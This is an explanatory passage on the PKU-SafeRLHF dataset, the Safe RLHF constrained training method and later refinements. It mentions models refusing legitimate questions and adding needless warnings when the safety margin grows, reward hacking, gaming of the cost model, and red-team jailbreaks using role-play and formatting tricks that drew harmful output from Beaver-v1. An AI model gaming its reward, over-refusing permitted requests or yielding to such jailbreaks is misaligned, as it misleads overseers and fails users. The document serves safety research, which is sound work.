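The group's main response to the problems with BeaverTails was a larger dataset. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 166,800 preferences and 265,000 labelled question-answer pairs based on 44,600 questions. PKU-Alignment's page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face lists 83,400 entries in the main preference dataset, exactly half the number of preferences in the paper, so the paper's figure probably includes each pair of answers twice.

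Language models wrote 77.6 per cent of the questions, following examples and safety rules written by people. Three versions of Alpaca, based on successive generations of Meta's models, generated the answers. A new filtering process reduced garbled or unclear text by 32 per cent compared with BeaverTails.

The safety labels grew from 14 categories to 19, and each unsafe pair also received one of three severity levels. For privacy, revealing a friend's contact details is minor, disclosing someone's health records is moderate, and leaking millions of people's records is severe. The levels were inspired by film and video game ratings and especially by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models.

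Adding categories did not solve the overlap between them. The correlation between economic crime and white-collar crime is 0.55, higher than the 0.41 between hate speech and discrimination in BeaverTails. Ji, Hong and colleagues again list overlapping categories and missing harms among the dataset's limitations.

The political judgements also remained, in a different form. The new list drops the "controversial topics" category but includes endangering national security and disrupting public order. Private discussion of "reactionary topics" counts as a minor harm, and an unauthorised medium-sized protest as a moderate one. The paper compares the pay of its 28 full-time annotators with Beijing's minimum wage, so the group had probably not yet broadened its annotator pool as planned.

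#### Help from GPT-4

The researchers later concluded that annotators had labeled BeaverTails inconsistently even after extensive training, and that checking the labels by hand had slowed the project. For the new dataset, GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them, and annotators made the final decision. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, and human inspectors and researchers then checked smaller samples.

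GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' 86.2 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for the annotators' labels. By this measure, GPT-4 was slightly better than the annotators at applying the researchers' rules. Every annotator now saw GPT-4's suggestions, which could also make the labels more uniform without making them more representative.

Ji, Hong and colleagues write that the new process made the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails, but the published figures don't show this. Agreement between annotators and researchers had reached 88 to 92 per cent for BeaverTails, and the standard for accepting a batch fell from 90 per cent to 85 per cent for the new labels. The new labels are more complicated, so lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse work.

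#### Results with the new data

A moderation model trained on the new labels distinguished safe from unsafe pairs with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 53 per cent for OpenAI's filter. It was much weaker on mild cases, correctly identifying only 47 per cent of minor harms as minor. Its lead over the other filters may be partly because it learned the group's own definition of harm.

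The researchers then retrained the three Alpaca models on each dataset. The table shows the percentage of times each retrained model beat the original, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness.

| Original model | BeaverTails, separate rankings | PKU-SafeRLHF, single ranking | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 76.8 / 83.7 | 81.4 / 86.1 | 87.3 / 86.5 |
| Alpaca 2 | 78.7 / 63.8 | 84.3 / 88.6 | 87.4 / 94.0 |
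| Alpaca 3 | 74.9 / 77.1 | 82.5 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 92.5 |

The new data gave better results on every measure. Better labels may not be the only reason, because the answers in BeaverTails all came from Alpaca 1, while the new dataset has answers from all three Alpaca models. On harmlessness, the advantage of the new data with separate rankings was under 3 points for Alpaca 1 but 30 points for Alpaca 2, which suggests that it helps to train a model on answers like its own. But when the researchers compared the retrained models directly, even the Alpaca 1 trained on the new data won at least 80 per cent of the time.

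Separate rankings also did better than a single ranking in every case, though for Alpaca 1's harmlessness the difference was only 0.4 points. But the researchers used ordinary RLHF with the single ranking and Safe RLHF with the separate ones, so the gains could come from the extra information in the labels, the constrained training, or both.

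## The Safe RLHF algorithm, October 2023

Safe RLHF treats a chatbot as a constrained Markov decision process. Helpfulness is the reward, harm is the cost, and the goal of training is the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within a limit. 机器之心 had already used the name for Beaver's training in May 2023, and the full method followed in October. Dai and colleagues believed it was the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

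Unlike the group's simulated robots, a chatbot has no exact measure of harm, so Dai and colleagues first had to train a network to estimate harm.

### The reward model and the cost model

Dai and colleagues collected safety labels and two separate rankings, as in BeaverTails, and used them to train two networks. Each began as a copy of LLaMA-7B with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

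The reward model, R, learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual Bradley-Terry way. If annotators found answer y₁ more helpful than answer y₂ to the same prompt, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂))

The cost model, C, learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Now let y₁ be the more harmful answer, and let s be +1 for an answer that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The loss is

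−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

The first term uses the ranking and is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two terms use the labels and are small when unsafe answers have costs well above zero and safe answers have costs well below it.

In the example of the user who has stolen a necklace and wants to avoid the police, one answer advises destroying the evidence (unsafe) and the other advises confessing (safe). If the cost model scores them 3 and 1, the ranking is correct, so the ranking term is only 0.13, and the unsafe answer's label adds 0.05. But the safe answer's score should be negative, so its label adds 1.31, for a total of 1.49. If training lowers both scores by 2, to 1 and −1, the ranking term stays at 0.13, each label term is now 0.31, and the total falls to 0.75. A loss based on rankings alone would be the same for both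 pairs of scores.

Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are Bradley-Terry comparisons too. They imagine an answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of zero. Labelling a real answer unsafe then means judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which has a probability of σ(C), where C is the real answer's cost. An annotator would therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of calling an answer with a cost of 3 unsafe, and about a 5 per cent chance for one with a cost of −3. These probabilities are only approximate, because the same scores also have to fit the rankings.

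To see whether the safety labels were necessary, the researchers trained an ordinary preference model on the harmlessness rankings from the first round. It predicted 69.5 per cent of the rankings correctly but, with zero as the boundary, only 55.4 per cent of the safety labels. Nothing ties such a model's zero to safety, but the researchers could find no other workable threshold because the scores for safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much. One likely reason is that annotators only compared answers to the same prompt. A model trained on those comparisons can score every answer to a question about bombs at around 5 and every answer to a question about cooking at around 8, and still rank the answers to each question correctly.

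With the labels, the first cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe and got 74.5 per cent of the rankings right. Classification accuracy fell to 84.5 per cent in the second round and was 85.9 per cent in the third, perhaps because the researchers had added prompts designed to fool the chatbot. The cost model therefore misjudged about one answer in seven in these later rounds, and the constraint can limit only the harm that the model detects.

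### From every answer to the average answer

The first objective in the paper is strict. Over all prompts x and answers y, it is to

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every answer

Dai and colleagues took this form from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. It would rule out every answer that the cost model scores as harmful, however rare. They dropped it because guaranteeing the safety of every possible answer is "not straightforward" with reinforcement learning. A language model chooses each word from a probability distribution and normally gives even very bad continuations a small chance. Training can make a harmful answer rarer, but the strict rule would require its probability to be exactly zero.

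The objective they actually use puts the average in place of the individual answer:

maximise J_R = average of R(y, x), subject to J_C = average of C(y, x) + d ≤ 0

The constant d is a safety margin, which Dai and colleagues describe in their conference slides as a setting "to overshoot the constraint". The average cost may be no higher than −d, so raising d from zero to 3 lowers the limit from zero to −3. The team set d to zero in the first round of training and to 3 in the second and third.

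Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9. The average is zero, so the chatbot meets the first limit even though one answer is almost certainly harmful. It fails the second limit, but a chatbot with nine answers at −5 and one at 15 averages −3 and passes both. The margin makes harmful answers less likely in practice, but it doesn't cap their number or severity.

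Applying the limit to the average rather than to every answer also gave the group a problem it already knew how to solve. The problem now has the same form as the robot tasks, where the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. Each answer corresponds to an episode, except that the reward and cost models score it only once it is finished.

### Training the chatbot and adjusting λ

A Lagrange multiplier turns the constrained problem into

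min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ × J_C(θ)

where θ stands for the language model's parameters. The "min" step trains the chatbot and the "max" step adjusts λ, which, as with the robots, rises while J_C is positive and falls while it is negative.

The rule for λ, which Dai and colleagues give in an appendix, is

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × J_C

where α is a learning rate. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. The table follows three updates with λ starting at 1, α at 0.04 and d at 3, as in the third round of training. The average costs are invented.

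| Update | Average cost | J_C | Change in ln λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.200 | 1.22 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.04 × 1.22 × 2 = 0.098 | 1.35 |
| 3 | −5 | −2 | 0.04 × 1.35 × (−2) = −0.108 | 1.21 |

At the second update, the average answer is already on the safe side of zero, but λ still rises because the limit is −3.

These small changes in λ can reverse what the chatbot learns about a particular prompt. Suppose a detailed harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −1. Training favours whichever has the higher reward − λ × cost. With λ at 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 0. With λ at 1.35, the refusal is ahead, by 0.35 to −0.04. The two score equally when λ is 1.25. By the third update, the chatbot's good average on other prompts has lowered λ below that value, so the harmful answer is ahead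 again, by 0.37 to 0.21.

Unlike the robot version of this rule in PPO-Lag, this one changes λ by an amount that depends on λ itself, so a small λ recovers slowly. If λ has fallen to 0.1 and the average cost jumps to 2, the next update raises λ by about 2 per cent, to 0.102. Dai and colleagues also estimate J_C from a moving average of recent costs, which adds some delay. Their statement that the multiplier "rapidly" reflects any change in harm is therefore too general. The Safe RLHF paper lists Dai and Ji's own remedy for lagging multipliers, Augmented PPO, only among techniques to try in future.

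#### Keeping the chatbot close to its starting point

The rest of the update is PPO-Lag with two additions for language models. The first is the pretraining loss, which trains the chatbot to keep predicting the text of its original instruction data. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the chatbot from the start of the round. A chatbot that drifts too far can produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

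Dai and colleagues subtract the drift penalty from the reward and also add it to the cost, which keeps its strength the same whatever λ is. PPO-Lag combines the two signals as (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). The penalty enters once through the reward and λ times through the cost, and dividing by 1 + λ brings the total back to one. If the penalty were only in the reward, it would weaken as λ rose, which is when the pressure to change the chatbot's behaviour is greatest.

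The printed formula seems to contain a mistake. It applies PPO's clipping to reward and cost separately, and the clipping works backwards for cost. When a word leads to harm, nothing limits how far a single batch of data can lower its probability. If the word has become more than 10 per cent more likely, the cost term becomes constant and stops correcting it. The group's robot software avoided this by combining the two signals before clipping, and the error may exist only in the paper.

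#### What the method does not guarantee

Unlike the exact version of MACPO, Safe RLHF has no theorem about staying within cost limits, and later researchers have tried to supply one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and points out that the method offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that provably converge to the best solution and need no reward model. It also treats a conversation as open-ended, whereas Safe RLHF scores one answer at a time.

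*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (November 2026), the most recent of these papers, sets a stricter requirement. Every policy that runs during training must satisfy all the harmlessness constraints, including the slightly altered policies that gather feedback. CPO's inventors wanted the same for robots. It is more urgent there, because a chatbot like Beaver talks only to researchers and paid annotators during training.

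### Three rounds of Beaver

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B and applied the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. They chose Alpaca partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which made improvement easy to see. In each round, the latest chatbot wrote three to six answers per prompt, annotators judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models, then the chatbot. Annotation took about two weeks per round, quality control another week, and training 10 to 20 hours. In total, the group spent about 70,000 US dollars on annotation and 120,000 on training equipment.

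From the second round, the researchers also did red-teaming, deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers. They added 464 of their own prompts in the second round and 636 in the third. Some successful attacks used role-play or buried the harmful request in a formatting instruction. When the researchers asked Beaver-v1 for a Python program that judged from a person's race whether they would be a good government official, it wrote one. In another case, it refused to name the ideal murder weapon but then suggested a small knife or a semi-automatic gun.

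The answers that annotators received changed a great deal from round to round. The table counts the pairs of answers by their safety labels.

| Round | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (answers from Alpaca) | 12,811 | 4,837 | 13,687 |
| 2 (mainly from Beaver-v1) | 18,786 | 5,398 | 6,339 |
| 3 (mainly from Beaver-v2) | 27,639 | 3,688 | 1,973 |

The share of answer pairs in which both answers were unsafe fell from 44 per cent to 6 per cent. This drop somewhat overstates the progress, because the mix of prompts also changed. The number of safety prompts that the chatbot already handled well rose from 379 in the first round to 2,471 in the third.

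#### How people and GPT-4 judged the results

For the final comparison, all the models answered the same evaluation prompts. Annotators labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca's answers harmful, and 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's. Alpaca's rate is so high because many of the prompts were designed to draw out harmful answers, so it doesn't show how often Alpaca gave them in ordinary use.

People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Beaver-v3's scores rose above Alpaca's by these amounts:

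| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human scores imply that Beaver-v3's answer would be judged more helpful than Alpaca's about 89 per cent of the time and less harmful about 80 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues call the human and GPT-4 scores "almost consistent". Both show large gains, but GPT-4's helpfulness score implies a win rate of about 80 per cent, well below the human figure.

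According to the final reward and cost models, the first two rounds mostly made the answers safer. By the third round the chatbot was already within its limit, and training mostly made it more helpful. This is the expected effect of a constraint, since extra safety beyond the limit earns no credit.

The human judges' assessments are good evidence that training changed the chatbot's behaviour. They are better evidence than the BeaverTails results, where the networks used for training also scored the finished models. They are weaker evidence that people in general would find Beaver safe, because the annotators had learned the group's definition of harm. GPT-4's instructions listed the same 14 categories of harm. When an answer was already safe, they also directed GPT-4 to look for "more helpful information" before giving its harmlessness score, which made helpfulness and harmlessness harder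 to separate.

Some of Beaver-v3's refusals are also debatable. When the researchers asked it to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, it declined and argued for equal access instead. They present this as an improvement on Beaver-v2, which had listed some advantages, but a student preparing for a debate might find Beaver-v2's answer more useful.

### Testing the parts of the method

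Dai and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out which parts of Safe RLHF mattered.

The first experiment removed the separate rankings. Annotators gave a single overall preference between answers from the first round, and the researchers used these preferences for ordinary RLHF with PPO. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time, compared with 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety when they judged the two separately. If each judgement was a choice between two answers, guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, so these differences are more significant than they look. The annotators' agreement with the researchers also fell, from at least 90 per cent to below 80 per cent. The resulting chatbot was clearly more helpful than Alpaca, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The experiment changed both the annotation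 and the training algorithm, so it can't show how much of the loss came from each.

In the second experiment, the team kept both models but replaced λ with a fixed weight, ν, a method known as reward shaping. They trained the chatbot on reward − ν × cost, with ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but Safe RLHF had better win rates against Alpaca.

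This result differs from the July trial in BeaverTails, where a fixed weight of 1 improved both scores and PPO-Lag made the chatbot less helpful. It also needs explaining in theory, because once λ settles, Safe RLHF is training with a nearly fixed weight, and a fixed weight of the same size should do about as well. The best value might lie between those the researchers tried, for example between 2 and 5. Alternatively, changing the weight during training may itself help, by dealing with the worst harms first and then easing off. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that a multiplier can find a good balance in one run when none of the seven guessed weights did. The designer still has to choose the limit, and the group moved its own from 0 to −3 after the first round.

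In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the cost model with a safety classifier trained on the safe and unsafe labels but not the rankings. This improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model did, possibly because training a classifier does little to separate bad answers from terrible ones, which gives the chatbot a weaker signal for gradual improvement. Together with the failure of the model trained only on rankings, this result is fairly strong evidence for combining labels and rankings.

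The researchers also had to choose when to stop training, because training too long against the same reward and cost models leads to reward hacking, where scores rise but answers get worse. They compared versions from different points in each run, using a small human evaluation and the automatic scores, and fully tested only the good ones. They did this for every method, so the comparisons are fair, but the need for this step means that the constraint alone did not prevent reward hacking.

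#### What the experiments left open

All the models had 7 billion parameters, so the results give little evidence about whether the method works as well on larger ones. The researchers wrote or selected the evaluation prompts themselves, because they knew of no existing set that covered both helpfulness and harmlessness. They included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, which makes the evaluation harder, but the same people wrote these prompts and the training attacks, and outsiders might try different attacks.

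Safe RLHF's design has two other limitations. It handles only single questions, so it can't deal with a user who approaches a harmful request gradually over several messages. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work. Safe RLHF also combines all 14 categories of harm into one cost, although a constrained Markov decision process can have a separate limit for each. A chatbot could therefore do badly on questions about self-harm and still meet the limit by being very safe about theft.

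### Did Meta copy the design?

Yang claims in lecture slides that Meta followed this design in Llama 2 and Llama 3. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published in July, describes training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, an important feature it shares with Safe RLHF. It appeared two months after the first Beaver release and three months before the Safe RLHF paper, so the timing allows for some influence from the Beaver code.

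But Meta gives a different source for the idea. Touvron and colleagues explain that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to judge both, and they credit this observation to a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Their reference list contains no work by the Peking University group, though someone at Meta may still have seen Beaver. Meta collected its human preferences in 14 weekly batches before publishing in July, so it must have started by about April, before Beaver came out. This makes copying less likely, although Meta may have decided to separate the two qualities later.

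The two systems also differ in the part that is most distinctive of Safe RLHF, the way they combine the scores. Llama 2 uses a fixed rule:

- if the prompt carries a safety tag, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score
- otherwise, use the helpfulness score

Llama 2's training rewards an answer to an ordinary prompt only for safety if its safety score is 0.10, and only for helpfulness if the score is 0.20. Safe RLHF always counts both scores and uses λ to change their relative weight. Llama 2 has no cost limit or multiplier. Until the model's fourth version, Meta's team fine-tuned it on the best of several sampled answers and did not use PPO.

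The two groups trained their safety models in more similar ways. Meta's annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe, and Touvron and colleagues added a term to the safety model's loss that trains it to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. This raised the share of unsafe answers that the model identified from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent. The label terms in the Safe RLHF cost model serve a similar purpose. The two groups probably arrived at this independently, since the BeaverTails paper, which already used positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones, appeared in July 2023, the same month as Meta's paper.

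The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the group's own paper. Dai and colleagues discuss Llama 2 as earlier work, criticise it for needing people to balance the scores by hand, and present their automatic multiplier as an improvement. They also cite work from 2022 that used different reward models for different qualities, so the basic idea is older than both Llama 2 and Beaver.

Llama 3 came late enough for Meta to have borrowed from the published paper, but there is little evidence that it did. According to *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), Meta describes the model's training as supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to match human preferences for helpfulness and safety. That description fits Llama 2 equally well, so it gives no reason to think that Meta had adopted a cost model or a constraint.

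Meta's results do give the group's approach some independent support. Meta's safety model predicted safety preferences better than its helpfulness model did (64.5 per cent to 62.8), and the helpfulness model was better on helpfulness (63.2 to 56.2). The company had over 1.4 million comparisons of its own, about 15 times as many as the three Beaver rounds produced, so separating the two qualities seems useful at a much larger scale than that of the Beijing experiments.

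Borrowing is better documented in PaddleNLP, a Chinese language-processing library. Its *RLHF* documentation states that the library's PPO code draws on the details of Beaver's, and the worked examples use some of the group's data and models. PaddleNLP credits the group for its implementation of PPO, the part of Safe RLHF that came from OpenAI.

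## What passed from robot control to language-model safety

Safe RLHF and the group's robot experiments share the same mathematical problem of maximising average reward while keeping average cost within a limit, but a chatbot's cost is very different from a robot's. The table compares Safe RLHF with its closest match among the robot methods, PPO-Lag, as used on the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks.

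| | PPO-Lag on a simulated robot | Safe RLHF on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines cost | The simulator | Annotators, through a cost model that learns from their labels and rankings |
| Possible costs | Zero or more | Above zero for harmful answers, below zero for harmless ones |
| What the limit covers | Average total cost of a 1,000-step episode | Average cost of an answer |
| Where the limit comes from | The benchmark's designers chose 25 | Safety labels fix the zero point, and the researchers choose a margin below it |
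| How λ changes | Rises when cost is over the limit, falls when it is under | The same, but more slowly when λ is small |
| Starting value of λ | 0.001 | 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds |
| Guarantee of staying within the limit | None | None |
| Learning agents | One | One |

### The same formula with a different kind of cost

The language-model work kept the constrained objective from robot control unchanged. It also kept the alternation between training the policy and adjusting λ, and the combined score, (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).

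The source of the cost changed most. A simulator calculates whether a robot is inside a hazard, so the robot can lower its cost only by staying out. For a chatbot, the cost model predicts what annotators would think of an answer, and it makes mistakes. The chatbot can therefore lower its cost either by giving less harmful answers or by giving answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

The formula is the same for language models as for robots, but it gives less protection because costs can now be negative. A robot's cost never falls below zero, so a limit on the average also restricts how often very bad episodes occur. With a limit of 25, at most one episode in four can cost 100 or more, because those episodes alone would bring the average to 25. A chatbot's harmless answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Dai and colleagues added a small penalty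 on large scores when they trained the later cost models, which makes extreme costs less likely but doesn't rule them out.

A cost limit of zero means more for language models than the limit of 25 per episode did for robots. Zero is roughly where annotators stop calling an answer safe, while 25 is just a convention of the benchmark. The later limit of −3 is also a convention, since no label corresponds to it.

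The new rule for λ also needed a new starting value. λ would need about 2,500 updates to double from the robot software's starting value of 0.001, given the learning rate of the later rounds and an average cost 5 above the limit. But training for Beaver-v1 lasted only about 300 steps. Starting λ at 0.5 or 1 makes harm count from the first update.

### No teams of agents

Safe RLHF has no multi-agent component. It trains one policy with one λ and has no equivalent of the mean action of 2018 or the turn-by-turn updates of HATRPO and MACPO. Users, annotators and red-teamers all affect the result, but the method models their prompts as draws from a fixed distribution. It therefore cannot represent a user adapting to the chatbot, much as one warehouse robot adapts to another, by rewording a question after a refusal.

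The citations in the Safe RLHF paper are consistent with this. The paper doesn't cite MACPO, HATRPO or even CPO, the single-agent method that MACPO extends. It does cite OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium when it calls for closer ties between safe reinforcement learning and language-model safety. In May 2023, 机器之心 had cited MACPO as evidence of the team's experience with constraints. That is reasonable evidence of experience, but it doesn't show that any part of MACPO went into the chatbot.

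### What came from other researchers

The constrained objective also came from outside the group. Dai and colleagues credit its strict form, in which every answer must be harmless, to a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and colleagues. They credit constrained Markov decision processes to Eitan Altman and the Lagrangian method to a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. The group brought practice in using these tools from its robot work, along with people who had written software for them.

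The group cited Chow's paper, *Risk-constrained reinforcement learning with percentile risk criteria*, for its objective, then replaced that objective with an average. Percentile criteria concern the worst few per cent of outcomes, which an average can hide.

The split between helpfulness and harmlessness has a separate history in language-model research, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* traces. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected separate data on the two qualities but trained a single reward model on both. Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used separate models and combined their scores directly. Safe RLHF then turned one of the two scores into a constraint.

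Dai and colleagues cite the DeepMind precedent, Glaese's paper, among works that use different reward models for different qualities, and again as the source of the safety classifier they tested in place of their cost model. These citations document the influence of language-model research on the split. Robot research may also have encouraged it, because safe reinforcement learning had always kept reward and cost apart, but that is an inference. Dai and colleagues don't explain which tradition first gave them the idea.

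### How a chatbot can meet the limit and still do harm

If 95 of a chatbot's answers have a cost of −3 and five have a cost of 10, the average cost is (95 × −3 + 5 × 10) / 100, or −2.35. The chatbot meets the first round's limit of zero even though 5 per cent of its answers are harmful.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To test whether it happens in practice, they started with a model whose average cost was already below zero but which still gave harmful answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training with the average constraint, which the model already met, did not make it safer.

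The available fix within Safe RLHF is to increase the safety margin, d. With d at 3, the value used in the later rounds, the example chatbot fails. It would pass if all five harmful answers were replaced with answers that have a cost of −3. But it would also pass if the harmful answers stayed and the other 95 became slightly more cautious, with a cost of about −3.7 each.

Which of these happens depends on how much helpfulness would be lost. Replacing a harmful answer lowers its cost by 13, so at a given λ, training favours the replacement only if it loses less than 13λ points of reward. A larger margin therefore makes the model less helpful on harmless questions, by adding warnings and refusals, and may still leave in place harmful answers that score very high on helpfulness.

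Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this trade-off is real. On the group's test prompts, a Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, so it would have met the limit even with a margin of 12. Yet the cost model classified 9.4 per cent of its answers as harmful, and the reward model rated it slightly less helpful than Alpaca.

Dai and colleagues also recommend adding checks before and after the model answers. The moderation model from BeaverTails could check the answers and block individual harmful ones that the average constraint let through. This is probably the more practical reply, although a filter trained on similar labels may miss the same harms as the cost model.

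### Counting only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so every harmless answer counts as zero, however cautious it is. In the example, the average becomes 5 × 10 / 100, or 0.5, and the chatbot can bring it to zero only by giving no harmful answers.

RePO trains harmless answers for helpfulness alone, and trains harmful ones on the same combination of reward and cost as PPO-Lag. RePO's weight λ rises whenever any answer is harmful, up to a maximum the researchers set, and never falls. Peng and colleagues proved that the ideal version, which has no maximum, is equivalent to the strict problem the Beijing group had set aside.

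The table compares the two methods. The first safety column gives the percentage of answers the group's cost model rated harmless, and the last gives the percentage GPT-4 rated safe on other prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Harmless (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 |
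| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 |

The Alpaca results are more revealing, because the two average costs are close but RePO gave fewer than half as many harmful answers. With Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so the gain may come partly from stronger overall pressure towards safety. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, however, because Peng and colleagues seem to have used the Alpaca-based model the Beijing group had released, rather than training one themselves under the same conditions.

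GPT-4's safety ratings are far lower than the group's own results, in which annotators labelled only 2.45 per cent of Beaver-v3's answers harmful. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much a safety percentage depends on the test.

RePO relies heavily on the cost model's zero point. If the cost model scores a harmful answer at −0.1, RePO trains the chatbot to make such answers more helpful but not safer. Safe RLHF would still train it to make them somewhat safer, as long as λ was above zero.

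### Greater confidence in the same average

Yaswanth Chittepu, Blossom Metevier and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Sony AI took a different approach in 2025. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), addresses the risk that a model looks safe on its training prompts but is not safe on average over all prompts.

HC-RLHF first sets some prompts aside. It trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

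average cost + K × standard deviation of costs ≤ cost limit

K is a positive number that depends on the desired confidence and the amount of data. The trained model then answers the reserved prompts, and a standard statistical test gives an upper estimate of its true average cost. If this estimate is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model.

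The example chatbot would pass the final test because the upper estimate from its 100 answers, at 90 per cent confidence, is about −2.0, well below zero. More data would only bring the estimate closer to −2.35. The pessimistic constraint discourages widely spread costs during training, but the guarantee still covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out a chatbot that gives harmful answers 5 per cent of the time.

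In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each, the method never returned a model whose average cost was over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the maximum the researchers allowed, there would be only about a 4 per cent chance of 30 successes in a row, so this is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. But every model passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well that test catches unsafe models.

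The researchers also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, training each method once per limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Setting a stricter limit for Safe RLHF may therefore not be enough to get a larger margin, though a single run at each limit can't establish how often it fails. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answer for helpfulness 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29.

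The guarantee holds only if users ask the same kinds of questions as in training, which an attacker won't do. To be useful, it also needs a cost model whose zero separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Safe RLHF trained its cost model on safety labels as well as rankings, but HC-RLHF used rankings alone. When Dai and colleagues tried that, zero was almost useless for telling safe answers from unsafe ones. HC-RLHF can therefore show with high confidence that the average score is below zero, but this doesn't mean that annotators would call the answers safe.

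### Limits on the worst answers

Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst answers, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the example chatbot, the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of answers is 10, regardless of the other 95 answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for rewards, which trains a model to improve the average reward of its worst responses.

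*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea in a method called RAD. RAD ranks the costs of a new model's answers from lowest to highest and compares them with the original model's costs at the same ranks. The designer can weight every rank equally or give more weight to the worst answers, and CVaR is one possible weighting.

Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any rank. RAD's constraint is looser because it adds up the improvements and ignores the ranks where the cost rose. With equal weights, a model could pass by making its harmless answers much more cautious while its most harmful answers got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires these cost increases to disappear, and report that the increases typically get close to zero by the end of training.

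They trained seven versions of RAD on BeaverTails data, starting from a model with 3 billion parameters. Their cost model rated 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 97 per cent for the CVaR version of RAD. They write that RAD consistently did better, but the equal-weight version averaged 92 per cent and another version 88 per cent, both below Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a safer tail than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so limiting the tail instead of the average can mean accepting a higher average cost.

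A better test used HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that were not in the training data, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version beat Safe RLHF on 28.6 per cent of prompts and lost on 24.9 per cent. A version that gave exponentially more weight to worse answers did better, winning on 28.0 per cent and losing on 19.9 per cent. The gains were modest, but the exponential version was also about as helpful as Safe RLHF, while the CVaR version was less helpful.

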